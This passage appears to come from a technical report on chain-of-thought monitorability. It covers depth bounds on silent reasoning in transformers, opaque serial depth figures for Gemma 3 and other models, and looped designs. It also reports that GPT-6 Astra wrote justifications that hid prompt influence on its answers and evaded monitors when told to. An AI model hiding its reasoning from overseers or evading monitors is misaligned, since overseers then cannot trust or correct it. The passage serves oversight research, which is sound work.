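In four of the six networks, the coset information occupied three dimensions. The average states for the 20 cosets lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each permutation in the input rotated the dodecahedron. The other two networks, both LSTMs, used seven dimensions, split into a three-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part. Replacing either part alone did not reliably transfer the coset. Distinguishing 20 cosets takes at least 4.3 bits by the counting argument for memory, and both encodings meet this bound.

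## When reasoning must be written out

A transformer with only a few layers can track five objects through any number of shuffles if it writes down the order after each one. To find each new order, it reads the previous one and applies a single shuffle. Researchers use the term *chain of thought* for the text that a language model writes for itself before it answers. The depth limits in the last two sections apply to a single pass through the network, but writing lets a model use many passes in sequence.

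This matters for oversight because people and monitoring programs can read the text. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that any long enough chain of serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the chain of thought. If so, a monitor that reads the text might catch a model planning something harmful. The argument is a certificate in outline, since it would let us infer from a model's architecture and its success at a hard task where some of its reasoning took place.

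### The only way back down

A language model runs once for each token it writes. Within these runs, information can move from one layer to the next, and attention can move it from earlier positions to later ones. Attention in layer 20 can use the output of layer 19 at earlier positions, but not the output of layer 30. A result that first appears in layer 30 can therefore reach later positions only from layer 31 onwards. Information can get from late layers back to early ones only through the token the model picks after the last layer, which becomes input to the first layer in the next run.

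Suppose a computation takes 100 steps, and each step uses one layer and needs the result of the previous step. A 12-layer model can do 12 steps per run, so it needs nine runs and must write at least eight tokens before the answer. Those tokens carry little information. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits.

Korbak and colleagues derive the externalized reasoning property from this picture. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, while the readability is an observation about current models. Korbak and colleagues add that other relevant reasoning may stay inside the network, and that nobody knows whether the most serious harms require difficult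 reasoning. They also distinguish the *necessity* of writing out reasoning, which is all a lower bound can support, from the *propensity* to do so, since models often write out reasoning they could have done silently.

It is hard to tell which tasks are "sufficiently difficult" to require written reasoning, because one layer can do more than one step of the obvious method. With pointer doubling, for example, a model can follow 1,000 references in 11 layers. An overseer therefore cannot determine whether a model had to write down any steps just by counting the steps a task appears to need.

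### What written steps add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes a chain of thought of *T* tokens can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with *T* gates can compute. It needs only a constant number of bits per number and a width proportional to log *n*. Each token records the output of one gate. The position encoding stores the gate's type and the locations of its two inputs, attention fetches those two values, and the model writes the result.

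Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in AC0 if its precision is also fixed, or in TC0 if its precision grows as log *n*, where *n* is the input length. With a polynomial number of written steps, it can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A number of steps proportional to *n* is enough to track five shuffled objects.

Very short chains add nothing in this theory. Li and colleagues proved that writing a number of tokens proportional to log *n* does not take a constant-precision transformer beyond AC0. A chain of *c* log2 *n* bits has only *n*^*c* possible values, so a polynomial-size circuit can try them all at once. For each candidate, the circuit checks in constant depth that every token is the one the model would have written, and it takes the answer from the candidate that passes. A real model can't do this even for ten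 tokens of 18 bits each, because they allow 2^180 chains, far too many for any network to try. Even ten written tokens may therefore let a model do something it could not do without them.

With constant precision, written steps provably add power, because tracking five shuffled objects lies outside AC0, the limit without written steps. If the precision grows as log *n*, that limit becomes TC0, and these results show a gain only if some problem in P lies outside TC0, which nobody has proved. Chen and colleagues proved a gain without assuming this for one task, the *L*-step composition described earlier. A one-layer decoder solves it with *L* written steps and a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log *n*, while an *L*-layer decoder that writes nothing needs a size that grows as a power of *n*. However, the proof rests on the same theorem as their depth bound, which for two layers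 of GPT-2's width applies only to texts of about 10^1047 tokens.

### How long the text has to be

A certificate would be more informative if it gave the minimum number of tokens a model must write. Sanford and colleagues proved such a bound for the *k*-hop task. To follow *k* hops in a text of *N* tokens, a one-layer decoder must write at least *k* tokens, unless heads × width × precision is at least of order *N*/*k*^6. Writing a number of tokens proportional to *k* is enough.

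The bound does not rely on a conjecture, but it is weak for the same reason as the one for recurrent networks. For four hops and a layer with 12 heads of dimension 64 at 16-bit precision, it rules anything out only when the input is longer than about 50 million tokens, ignoring constants. It also covers only one layer. Sanford and colleagues left open whether a similar bound holds for deeper models, and their six-layer transformers followed 16 hops without writing out any steps.

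*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, by Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), covers any fixed number of layers, but only if each attention head picks out exactly one position. For parity, the chain must then grow at least in proportion to the number of input bits. The proof goes as follows:

1. Fix the values of some of the input bits so that every number inside the network depends on at most *c* of the bits that remain free. Here *c* does not depend on the length of the input.
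2. Each written token now depends on a bounded number of free bits. Fixing those bits as well fixes the token.
3. If the chain is much shorter than the input, we can fix every token in it, and with them the answer, while some input bits are still free.
4. Flipping one of the free bits changes the parity but not the answer, so the network is wrong on one of the two inputs.

The same method gives linear bounds for multiplying two numbers, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. These bounds are all within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

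Like Hahn's theorem, the parity bound does not apply to commercial models, because soft attention can compute parity in a single pass. Trained models still need more written steps than this theory requires, which brings them closer to the bound. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and had them write the running parity only once every *k* bits. The models succeeded when *k* was at most about three. This result is evidence about what models learn, so a different training method could change it.

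### Why a row of dots does not help with serial steps

Some models answer better after they write meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots. These *filler tokens* give the network more positions to compute in. Suppose a model has to decide whether any two of 50 numbers add up to 100. If it writes 1,225 dots, one for each possible pair, each dot's position can fetch and check its pair in parallel with the others, and the last position can then look for a match.

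Writing dots in place of reasoning steps does not help when each step needs the result of the one before. Every dot is the same whatever the model computes, so it carries no result from the late layers back to the early ones. The network could process the whole row of dots at once, and any path through it would pass through each layer only once. A model that chooses when to stop can pass on a little information through the number of dots, but a row of up to 1,000 dots carries only about 10 bits.

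*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a theorem about trained models. It defines the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. If we replace any transformer's chain of thought with text that does not depend on the chain, such as dots or a restatement of the question, the accuracy of its answer is at most the ceiling, however developers trained the model. For lists of permutations from A5, the ceiling is one in sixty, the same as random guessing. When precision grows as log *n*, this A5 result assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.

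A further theorem shows that if a constant-depth computation could produce chains close to the model's own, it could replace the model, and the accuracy would again be near the ceiling. So when a model beats the ceiling, its tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input, and a long chain that the model could have written all at once would not be enough.

Small four-layer transformers correctly multiplied lists of 8 to 128 permutations when they wrote out each running product. When He and colleagues erased the finished chain of products, accuracy fell to chance. Models that didn't write out the products did well only up to a list length that increased with the number of layers. On parity, too, Amiri and colleagues found that written steps helped much more than rows of dots, even when the rows were much longer than the input.

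He and colleagues also erased the reasoning chains of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH-500. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in the chains did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chains. The drop shows that these models relied on their text, but not that every transformer would have to, because nobody knows how well a transformer could do on these problems without written reasoning.

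### Opaque serial depth

The theorems about TC0 describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but an overseer needs a number for one model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between two points that people can read.

The first is a list of permitted gates, each of which adds one to the depth. A gate may either combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or maximum, or apply a function made of smooth (analytic) pieces, such as the exponential, to a single number. All numbers have the same fixed precision.

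The second is a limit on size. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function with size at most polynomial in the number of parameters. This excludes lookup tables, which have a depth of only about *n* for *n* inputs. Without the limit, a network that did very long serial computations could count as shallow just because a table could in principle store all its answers.

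The limit makes little difference for current transformers. At full context length, the smallest Gemma 3 model in the study takes in 32,768 vectors of 1,152 numbers each, or about 38 million numbers in total, so the table would be far deeper than the network. The limit matters for future designs that could reuse the same parameters for a very long computation.

The third part is a choice of readable nodes, the values in the computation that people can understand. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth needed to compute one readable node from the others. For an ordinary language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose the tokens as the readable nodes, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one run of the network on the longest text it accepts. They have no formal test for whether a value is readable, so the choice is a matter of judgement.

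A small network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU. That takes 2 levels.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1 level), adds the products in pairs (2 levels) and applies the ReLU (1 level), which makes 4.
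- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds the products, which takes 3.

The total, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, is only an upper bound, and here it is far above the minimum. With fixed weights, the network computes a piecewise linear function from one number to another. The definition allows any such function as a single gate, so the network's depth under it is 1. Finding the minimum is intractable in general, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute only upper bounds.

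### The figures for Gemma 3

They worked out these bounds by hand for four Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that computes them from a model's code. The table gives the results at each model's maximum context length, about 32,000 tokens for the 1B model and 128,000 for the others.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
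| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program overestimates the hand-calculated depth by about 28%, partly because it counts some additions as separate steps when they could join a larger sum. It runs in seconds, while checking a new architecture by hand can take hours. The overestimate makes it harder to certify that a task exceeds the model's depth, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

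A depth of 4,490 counts levels of computation, not steps of reasoning. Most layers of the 1B model attend only to the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. Attention accounts for 71 levels, the feed-forward part for 28, and adding results to the residual stream for 2. The remaining 68 come from four normalisation steps, which do little more than rescale vectors.

For a text of *T* tokens, the 1B model's depth is at most 4,370 + 8 log2 *T*, so filler tokens can add little depth. If the model pads a text of 1,024 tokens with dots to 32,768, the bound rises from 4,450 to 4,490, an increase of less than 1%. If it writes 31,744 meaningful tokens instead, each one can build on the last, and the total depth can grow by more than 4,000 levels per token.

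### The missing bound on the task

Gemma 3 1B has an opaque serial depth of at most 4,490, so if it does a task that needs a greater depth, it must pass some intermediate result through its text. The table gives the model's depth as an upper bound on silent computation, which is the kind of bound this argument needs. To certify that the model used its text, we also need a lower bound on the depth the task requires, and the known lower bounds are far too small.

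The best depth bounds for explicit problems come from size bounds on *formulas*, circuits in which each gate feeds only one other gate. A formula of depth *d* with two-input gates has at most 2^*d* places for inputs. According to *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* (Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), the best proved lower bound on formula size for an explicit function is about *n*^3, which gives a depth of at least about 3 log2 *n*. *Quantum precomputation* (2025) notes that depth bounds had not improved beyond this for over 30 years.

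At full length, the 1B model reads 32,768 tokens of 18 bits each, or 589,824 bits. For an input of that size, 3 log2 *n* is about 58, while the model's depth may be as high as 4,490. For the 27B model, the figures are about 63 and 11,662. The input would need about 10^450 bits for 3 log2 *n* to exceed 4,490. Even this comparison overstates the lower bound relative to the model's depth, because the bound counts Boolean gates, while a single gate in the definition of opaque serial depth can multiply two 16-bit numbers, which takes many Boolean levels.

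A counting argument shows that almost every function of 5,000 bits needs a circuit of depth close to 5,000. But almost all of these functions also need exponentially many gates, so no model could compute them with a chain of thought of feasible length. A useful certificate requires a task with a reasonably small circuit that nobody can make shallow.

### Planning and P versus NC

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest planning as an example. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. The planner has to choose actions that maximise the expected total reward.

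For a planning problem with 60 states and four actions, the standard method works backwards from the end of the plan. At each step, it multiplies the value of every possible next state by its probability (1 level), adds up the products and the reward (6 levels), and picks the best of the four actions (2 levels). Each step takes 9 levels, so planning 512 steps ahead takes 4,608, slightly more than the 1B model's 4,490.

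The model does not necessarily have to write anything down, because a much shallower method exists if every action has only one possible outcome. The method computes the best reward for getting from each state to every other state in one step, then in two, four, eight and so on. Each doubling adds two rewards and takes the maximum over 60 halfway points, which together take 7 levels. Nine doublings cover 512 steps, so computing the whole plan takes a depth of about 70.

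When outcomes depend on chance, a plan can't be split into halves that are solved independently, because the best actions in the first half depend on the value of every state in which it might end. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning of this kind is *P-complete*, so a shallow method for it would give one for every problem in P. A problem has a shallow method if it is in *NC*, the class of problems solved by circuits of polynomial size whose depth is bounded by some power of log *n*, where *n* is the input size. Planning under chance therefore lacks a shallow method only if P and NC differ, and whether they do has been an open question since 1981.

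A proof that P ≠ NC would not complete the certificate either. An overseer lacks a concrete depth bound for one task at one size, such as 60 states and 512 steps, and the proof would not give one because it would be asymptotic. A task in NC can also be too deep for a given model. For the 1B model's full input, (log2 *n*)^3 is about 7,000, so a task that needed that much depth would be in NC and still exceed 4,490.

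### Where these questions stood at the end of 2026

As of November 2026, mathematicians could not yet separate P even from NC1, which is contained in NC. Chukhin and colleagues work on a long-standing plan to separate them. The plan combines two functions by applying one to each row of a table of bits and the other to the results. Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson conjectured in 1995 that the circuit depth needed for the combination is about the sum of the depths needed for the two functions. If this is true, combining functions this way repeatedly would produce a problem in P that needs depth greater than any constant multiple of log *n*.

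A method could work on whichever row is easiest, but Chukhin and colleagues proved that a choice among polynomially many different inputs lowers the required depth by at most O(log *n*). They also disproved one version of another conjecture in the same programme.

Even a full proof of the 1995 conjecture would leave most of the gap. A hard function of 18 bits has a depth of about 18. Nesting it four levels deep takes 18^4 = 104,976 input bits, plus 262,144 bits to describe the function. Together these fit in the 1B model's context, but a fifth level would not. The conjecture would then give a depth of about 72, compared with 58 today.

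The lower bounds that AI systems proved in the autumn of 2026 mostly concern size. In October, the best explicit bound for general circuits was about 3.5*n* gates, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). In November, OpenAI surpassed it with a superlinear bound for deciding whether all items in a list are different. But a circuit of depth *d* can have almost 2^*d* gates, so a size slightly above *n* implies only a depth slightly above log2 *n*, which is less than the old formula bound. Aaronson reports another size bound from OpenAI, a proof that the Fourier transform of *N* numbers takes *N*(log *N*)^(1/2 + o(1)) linear gates.

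The proof of VP ≠ VNP comes closer to a depth bound. As Aaronson explains, Anthropic's version shows that the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix needs circuits of additions and multiplications whose size is at least exponential in (log *n*)^(4/3), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Their depth must then be at least of order (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log *n*. But the bound does not carry over to opaque serial depth, which also allows maxima and arbitrary smooth functions. The permanent is also a poor example of a task that becomes feasible once a model writes its steps down, because it needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications.

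Fortnow (2026) observed in *Open No More* that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October brought P versus NP closer to a solution. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself show that P ≠ NC. Some cryptographic schemes already rely on the assumption that certain functions are inherently sequential, so these functions are natural candidates for a conditional certificate. An overseer would still have to connect them to a task worth monitoring.

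### The claim at its proper strength

According to the theory, if a task needs a depth of more than 4,490 and Gemma 3 1B does it, some intermediate result went through the text. Nobody has proved that any explicit task of realistic size needs that much depth. The case for a particular task therefore relies on nobody having found a shallow method for it, and on tests in which models fail without their chain of thought. Both kinds of evidence can change. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that recent frontier models have become better at working without written reasoning, and that this already casts doubt on the future of monitoring it.

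Even a large lower bound on a task's depth could require only a few written tokens. Suppose someone proved that a task needs a depth of 100,000. Each run of the 1B model supplies a depth of at most 4,490, so the model would need at least 23 runs and would have to write at least 22 tokens before the answer. Those 22 tokens hold at most 396 bits. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the certificate would guarantee only that some of them carried intermediate results, not which ones.

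## How much current and planned models can compute without writing it out

Silent reasoning is limited in ordinary transformers because a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token. Other designs add other routes, which may let a model run a very long computation while writing nothing, or only dots.

### Depth by design

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between two readable points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived how it grows in several model designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) added looped models, which run the same layers several times before each token. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width and *T* the number of tokens. Logarithms are base 2.

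| Design | What can carry unread results onward | Depth, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing, beyond a single pass | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent layers | A state that passes from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Looped layers, *k* rounds | The output of each round | *k* times the depth of one round |
| Continuous latent reasoning, *R* steps | The last layer's vector, which becomes the next input | *RL*(log *T* + log *D*) |
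| Text diffusion | Nothing, if every draft counts as readable | The depth of one pass |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Stored vectors from earlier queries | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

For a model the size of Gemma 3 1B (26 layers, 32,768 tokens and a width of 1,152), the formulas give about 650 for the standard design, 330,000 for recurrent layers and 650,000 for 1,000 steps of latent reasoning. The formulas leave out constants, so only the rough ratios matter.

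The recurrent figure is an upper bound, and for some designs it is far too high. A scan can compute Mamba's states, so Mamba's depth is only moderately above a transformer's, even when engineers run it one token at a time. In a truly recurrent design such as an LSTM, depth grows with the length of the text.

Looping alone need not add depth, since two rounds of 60 layers are as deep as one round of 120. But Baert (2026) points out in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* that the key-value cache can change this. Suppose a model runs ten rounds per token but has cache space for only five, so that round 6 overwrites what round 1 stored. In round 1 of the next token, the model then reads results from round 6 of the previous token. Late results now reach early rounds without passing through the text, and depth grows with every token. In such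 a model, a row of dots would help with serial steps, because each dot lets the hidden computation continue. The paper on Huginn, a published looped model, describes a cache of this kind.

A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it in rounds. If each round passes on only the draft, the unwritten computation in each round is counted separately. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, also passes on continuous vectors, so its unwritten computation adds up across rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that even a readable draft may not explain anything, whereas a chain of thought often sets out the reasoning.

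A model with an unreadable memory can fetch vectors it stored during an earlier query, work on them further and store the result. Any limit on depth would have to count every run of the model since the memory was last empty.

### Which outputs count as readable

These depths depend on which values count as readable. If the vectors in latent reasoning counted, that design would be no deeper than a standard transformer. To decide whether a value is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that value alone, or looking at what training optimised the value to do. Training a model to predict human text, for example, favours using words in their ordinary sense.

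Sheffield and colleagues, who did the work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the argument from training into rules. They call an output *natural-language-rooted* if it meets three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to imitate human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every possible output got its meaning from that pre-training, or has a meaning that people assigned to it individually.
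- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as some other type of data.

The rules also forbid training that sends gradients back through the outputs, because gradients would push the outputs towards whatever helps the next layer, regardless of what those outputs mean to people. *NLS depth* is the opaque serial depth when only natural-language-rooted outputs count as readable.

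This standard excludes some designs that a looser one would allow. One training method gives a model a vocabulary of invented tokens to reason in. These carry few bits, as words do, but no human text gives them a meaning, so each reasoning step adds to the depth. Another design could turn a network's internal vectors into English paragraphs and back after each pass. If training optimised the paragraphs to reconstruct the vectors, they wouldn't count as readable either, because they might look like sensible English and still be a code for the hidden state.

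Ordinary reinforcement learning never changes NLS depth, even if it leaves the chain of thought garbled. Sheffield and colleagues defined the measure this way so that a company can work out a planned model's depth before training it.

### The depth of open models

NLS depth uses stronger gates than the earlier definition. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to 10^26 gates. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a text of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly

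*L* × (4 log2 *d* + log2 *S* + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Most of it comes from the long sums in matrix multiplication. For Gemma 3 1B, log2 *d* rounds up to 11 and log2 *S* is 15, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. It assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, which only four of Gemma's layers do. A detailed count by Sheffield and colleagues gives 79 levels for each of those four, 73 for each of the other 22, and 32 for choosing the next token, which makes 1,954.

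That is less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. One gate can now multiply two numbers by their weights and add the products, and most of the normalisation runs alongside other work without adding levels.

The smaller figure doesn't make a certificate easier to get, because a lower bound on the task must hold against the stronger gates. Any function of 64 bits has a Boolean circuit of depth about 64, so the best proved depth bound for an explicit task on the 1B model's full input, about 58 Boolean levels, guarantees no more than one level of these gates. A task whose answer depends on the whole input gives a better bound of 15 levels, because combining 32,768 tokens two at a time takes that many.

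Sheffield and colleagues surveyed open models that reason in text and found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those used for each token). If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers scale parameters and data together, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

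Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may be even shallower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave a depth of 4,096 for one with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Part of the gap is due to the first model having 28 layers and Gemma having 48.

Two models in the survey have much more depth per layer than the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs an iterative normalisation twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning that matters to an overseer. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 gets its extra depth from recurrent layers called DeltaNets. A parallel method can compute these too, with somewhat more depth than for Mamba. Sheffield and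 colleagues find this case somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if Kimi had reached the same depth by stacking layers.

### What is reported and what is confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

For closed models, outsiders depend on what the companies disclose. In September 2026, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) wrote that the model uses *recurrent depth*, or looped layers, and that part of its reasoning therefore never appears in natural language. The claim about the architecture came from the technology publication The Information and remains a press report. Sheffield and colleagues say only that the model "may" be looped. Raschka (2026) suggests that the reporter may have misunderstood the method. He adds that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also do more of its work unseen.

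*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes a response from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If "depth" means the longest unread path through a whole answer, this rules out some alarming designs. Baert notes that Pachocki did not say whether the comparison covers one token or a whole text, or how the model's cache works. Outsiders also can't work out Astra's depth from the ratio, because they don't know GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

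OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the model's written reasoning has become less useful for oversight. In the tests, a second model, the monitor, reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. At most lengths of reasoning, the monitor did worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains, some of them empty, and much of the gap between the models disappeared when testers compared long chains of equal length. The gap remained in two sets of tests, where changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers but its written reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change. Astra was also better than Sol at evading monitors when testers told it to.

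The cause is uncertain. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought, but that leaves open whether the architecture changed. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly to the loss of monitorability.

### Publishing the figures

A certificate for Astra fails at the step that places the network in an architecture class, because an outsider who sees only its answers cannot easily tell which class it belongs to. If Astra is an ordinary transformer, or loops without sharing its cache between rounds, its depth is that of one pass. If it loops and shares the cache, its depth could grow with every token it writes.

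Several groups have therefore asked companies to disclose more. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its design secret report its model's NLS depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated the same way for both. A statement such as "four times Gemma 3 27B" would give outsiders a figure for depth while revealing little about the design. Sheffield and colleagues also want companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one, because a shallow model might learn a hidden code that way. An auditor who can only query a model could not verify any of these disclosures.

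The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, goes beyond disclosure. It advises developers to prefer, other things being equal, architectures that need written reasoning for serial work, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* instead proposes third-party access and four published indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the text helps them do so. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed the full set. These indicators describe the text a trained model writes, so they complement a depth figure, which describes how much serial work the architecture allows without written reasoning.

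### What models do when they cannot write

No theorem gives the depth that a realistic task needs, so researchers measure what models can do when they must answer immediately. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) does this with easy mathematics problems. A model's *no-chain-of-thought time horizon* is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it without writing anything first. The times are approximate because Greenblatt had a language model estimate how long a typical contestant in AIME, a school mathematics competition, would need for each problem.

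*Think Fast*, by Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026), applied the idea to a few dozen benchmarks, including arithmetic, chess puzzles, coding and the detection of sabotage. In most of them, the answer is a single token. The researchers fit a logistic curve to success rates against the time humans need, and took the horizon to be the time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.5 this was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, as they recall in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). They had expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

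Astra probably passed the 2028 figure within months. It scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The raw fit on single-token tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that the data do not support total failure on two-hour tasks and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, against 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's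 figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

The time a person needs for a task is also a poor guide to the depth it requires. A person may need an hour to make 1,000 independent checks, while a shallow network can make them all at once. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles but over two hours on a test of detecting sabotage from a record of actions.

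Other tests measure serial steps more directly. Subramani (2026) wrote 24 questions, most of which chain several facts together, and ran each at least 20 times on both Astra and Sol with no reasoning tokens. In one, the model has to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy was 70% and Sol's was zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birth city, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. The questions were new, so Astra had not memorised the answers. But Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes, so a horizon of 30 minutes in mathematics does not carry over to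 chains of facts.

Baert tested models on long chains of small arithmetic steps. Astra reached 50% success at chains about seven times as long as GPT-4 could handle. Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, but it still outperformed the other models by roughly a factor of three on versions that block the most obvious shortcuts.

If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, it apparently gets more steps out of each level of depth. This is possible because a depth limit does not determine how much of that depth a model has learned to use. A hidden recurrent path would also explain the result. Astra's perfect score on look-up chains of up to ten hops does not show which explanation is right, since ten hops need only five layers with pointer doubling and eleven with the step-by-step method.

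Results with filler tokens are just as ambiguous. With 500 counting tokens added to the prompt, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to 89%. Extra positions allow more parallel work in an ordinary transformer, which could explain the gain. But in a looped model with a shared cache, they could also allow more serial steps.

### A measurement in place of a theorem

Even if no one has proved a depth bound for a task, an auditor can show that a model fails the task when it cannot write out its steps and succeeds when it can. This result applies only to that model under those test conditions, whereas a proved bound would apply to every network of the same depth.

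Success without writing is stronger evidence than failure, because it shows directly that the text was unnecessary. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or some filler tokens, or it might have failed on purpose. Fine-tuning a model to answer at once reduces these doubts, but it may also teach the model new abilities. Sheffield and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to separate these from the abilities the model already had, and that nobody can test a model before it exists.

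The 50% threshold is also poorly suited to oversight, because an overseer needs to know which tasks a model almost never completes without writing out its reasoning. On the curve that puts Astra's 50% threshold at 19 minutes, success falls to 10% only at about 16 hours, even though the researchers had assumed complete failure on ten benchmarks of two hours or more. This mainly shows that a single curve fits the data badly. An overseer would need to actually test the model on long tasks that resemble the behaviour the monitor should catch.

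### Necessary text can still be unreadable or incomplete

Even if a model must write to finish a task, people may not be able to understand what it writes. A depth bound requires only that some tokens carry intermediate results, and those tokens could be in a private code instead of plain English. NLS depth doesn't distinguish between the two, because garbled text still counts as readable. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier models and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning, although the Institute's testers could generally follow its reasoning.

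Sheffield and colleagues discuss a partial test for hidden codes. A second model paraphrases each piece of reasoning before the first model continues. If performance stays the same, the first model probably does not depend on information hidden in its exact wording. The paraphrasing has to be frequent, because otherwise the first model could carry out several coded steps and then state the result plainly before the next paraphrase.

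Readable text can also leave things out, as Astra's did in the tests where a change to the prompt shifted its answers. Sheffield and colleagues warn that training a model directly on how its chain of thought looks could make the text less faithful, or make a loss of faithfulness harder to notice. Such training leaves NLS depth unchanged. A depth bound also does not cover decisions that need very little serial computation. The decision to take a forbidden shortcut probably needs very little, so a model could make it without writing anything down.

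## How many features a given number of neurons can compute

An overseer who wants to detect a decision that a model never writes down has to look at the network's internal values. The obvious place to start is its *neurons*, the hidden units in the feed-forward parts. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. If every neuron represented one recognisable property, people could interpret the network one neuron at a time.

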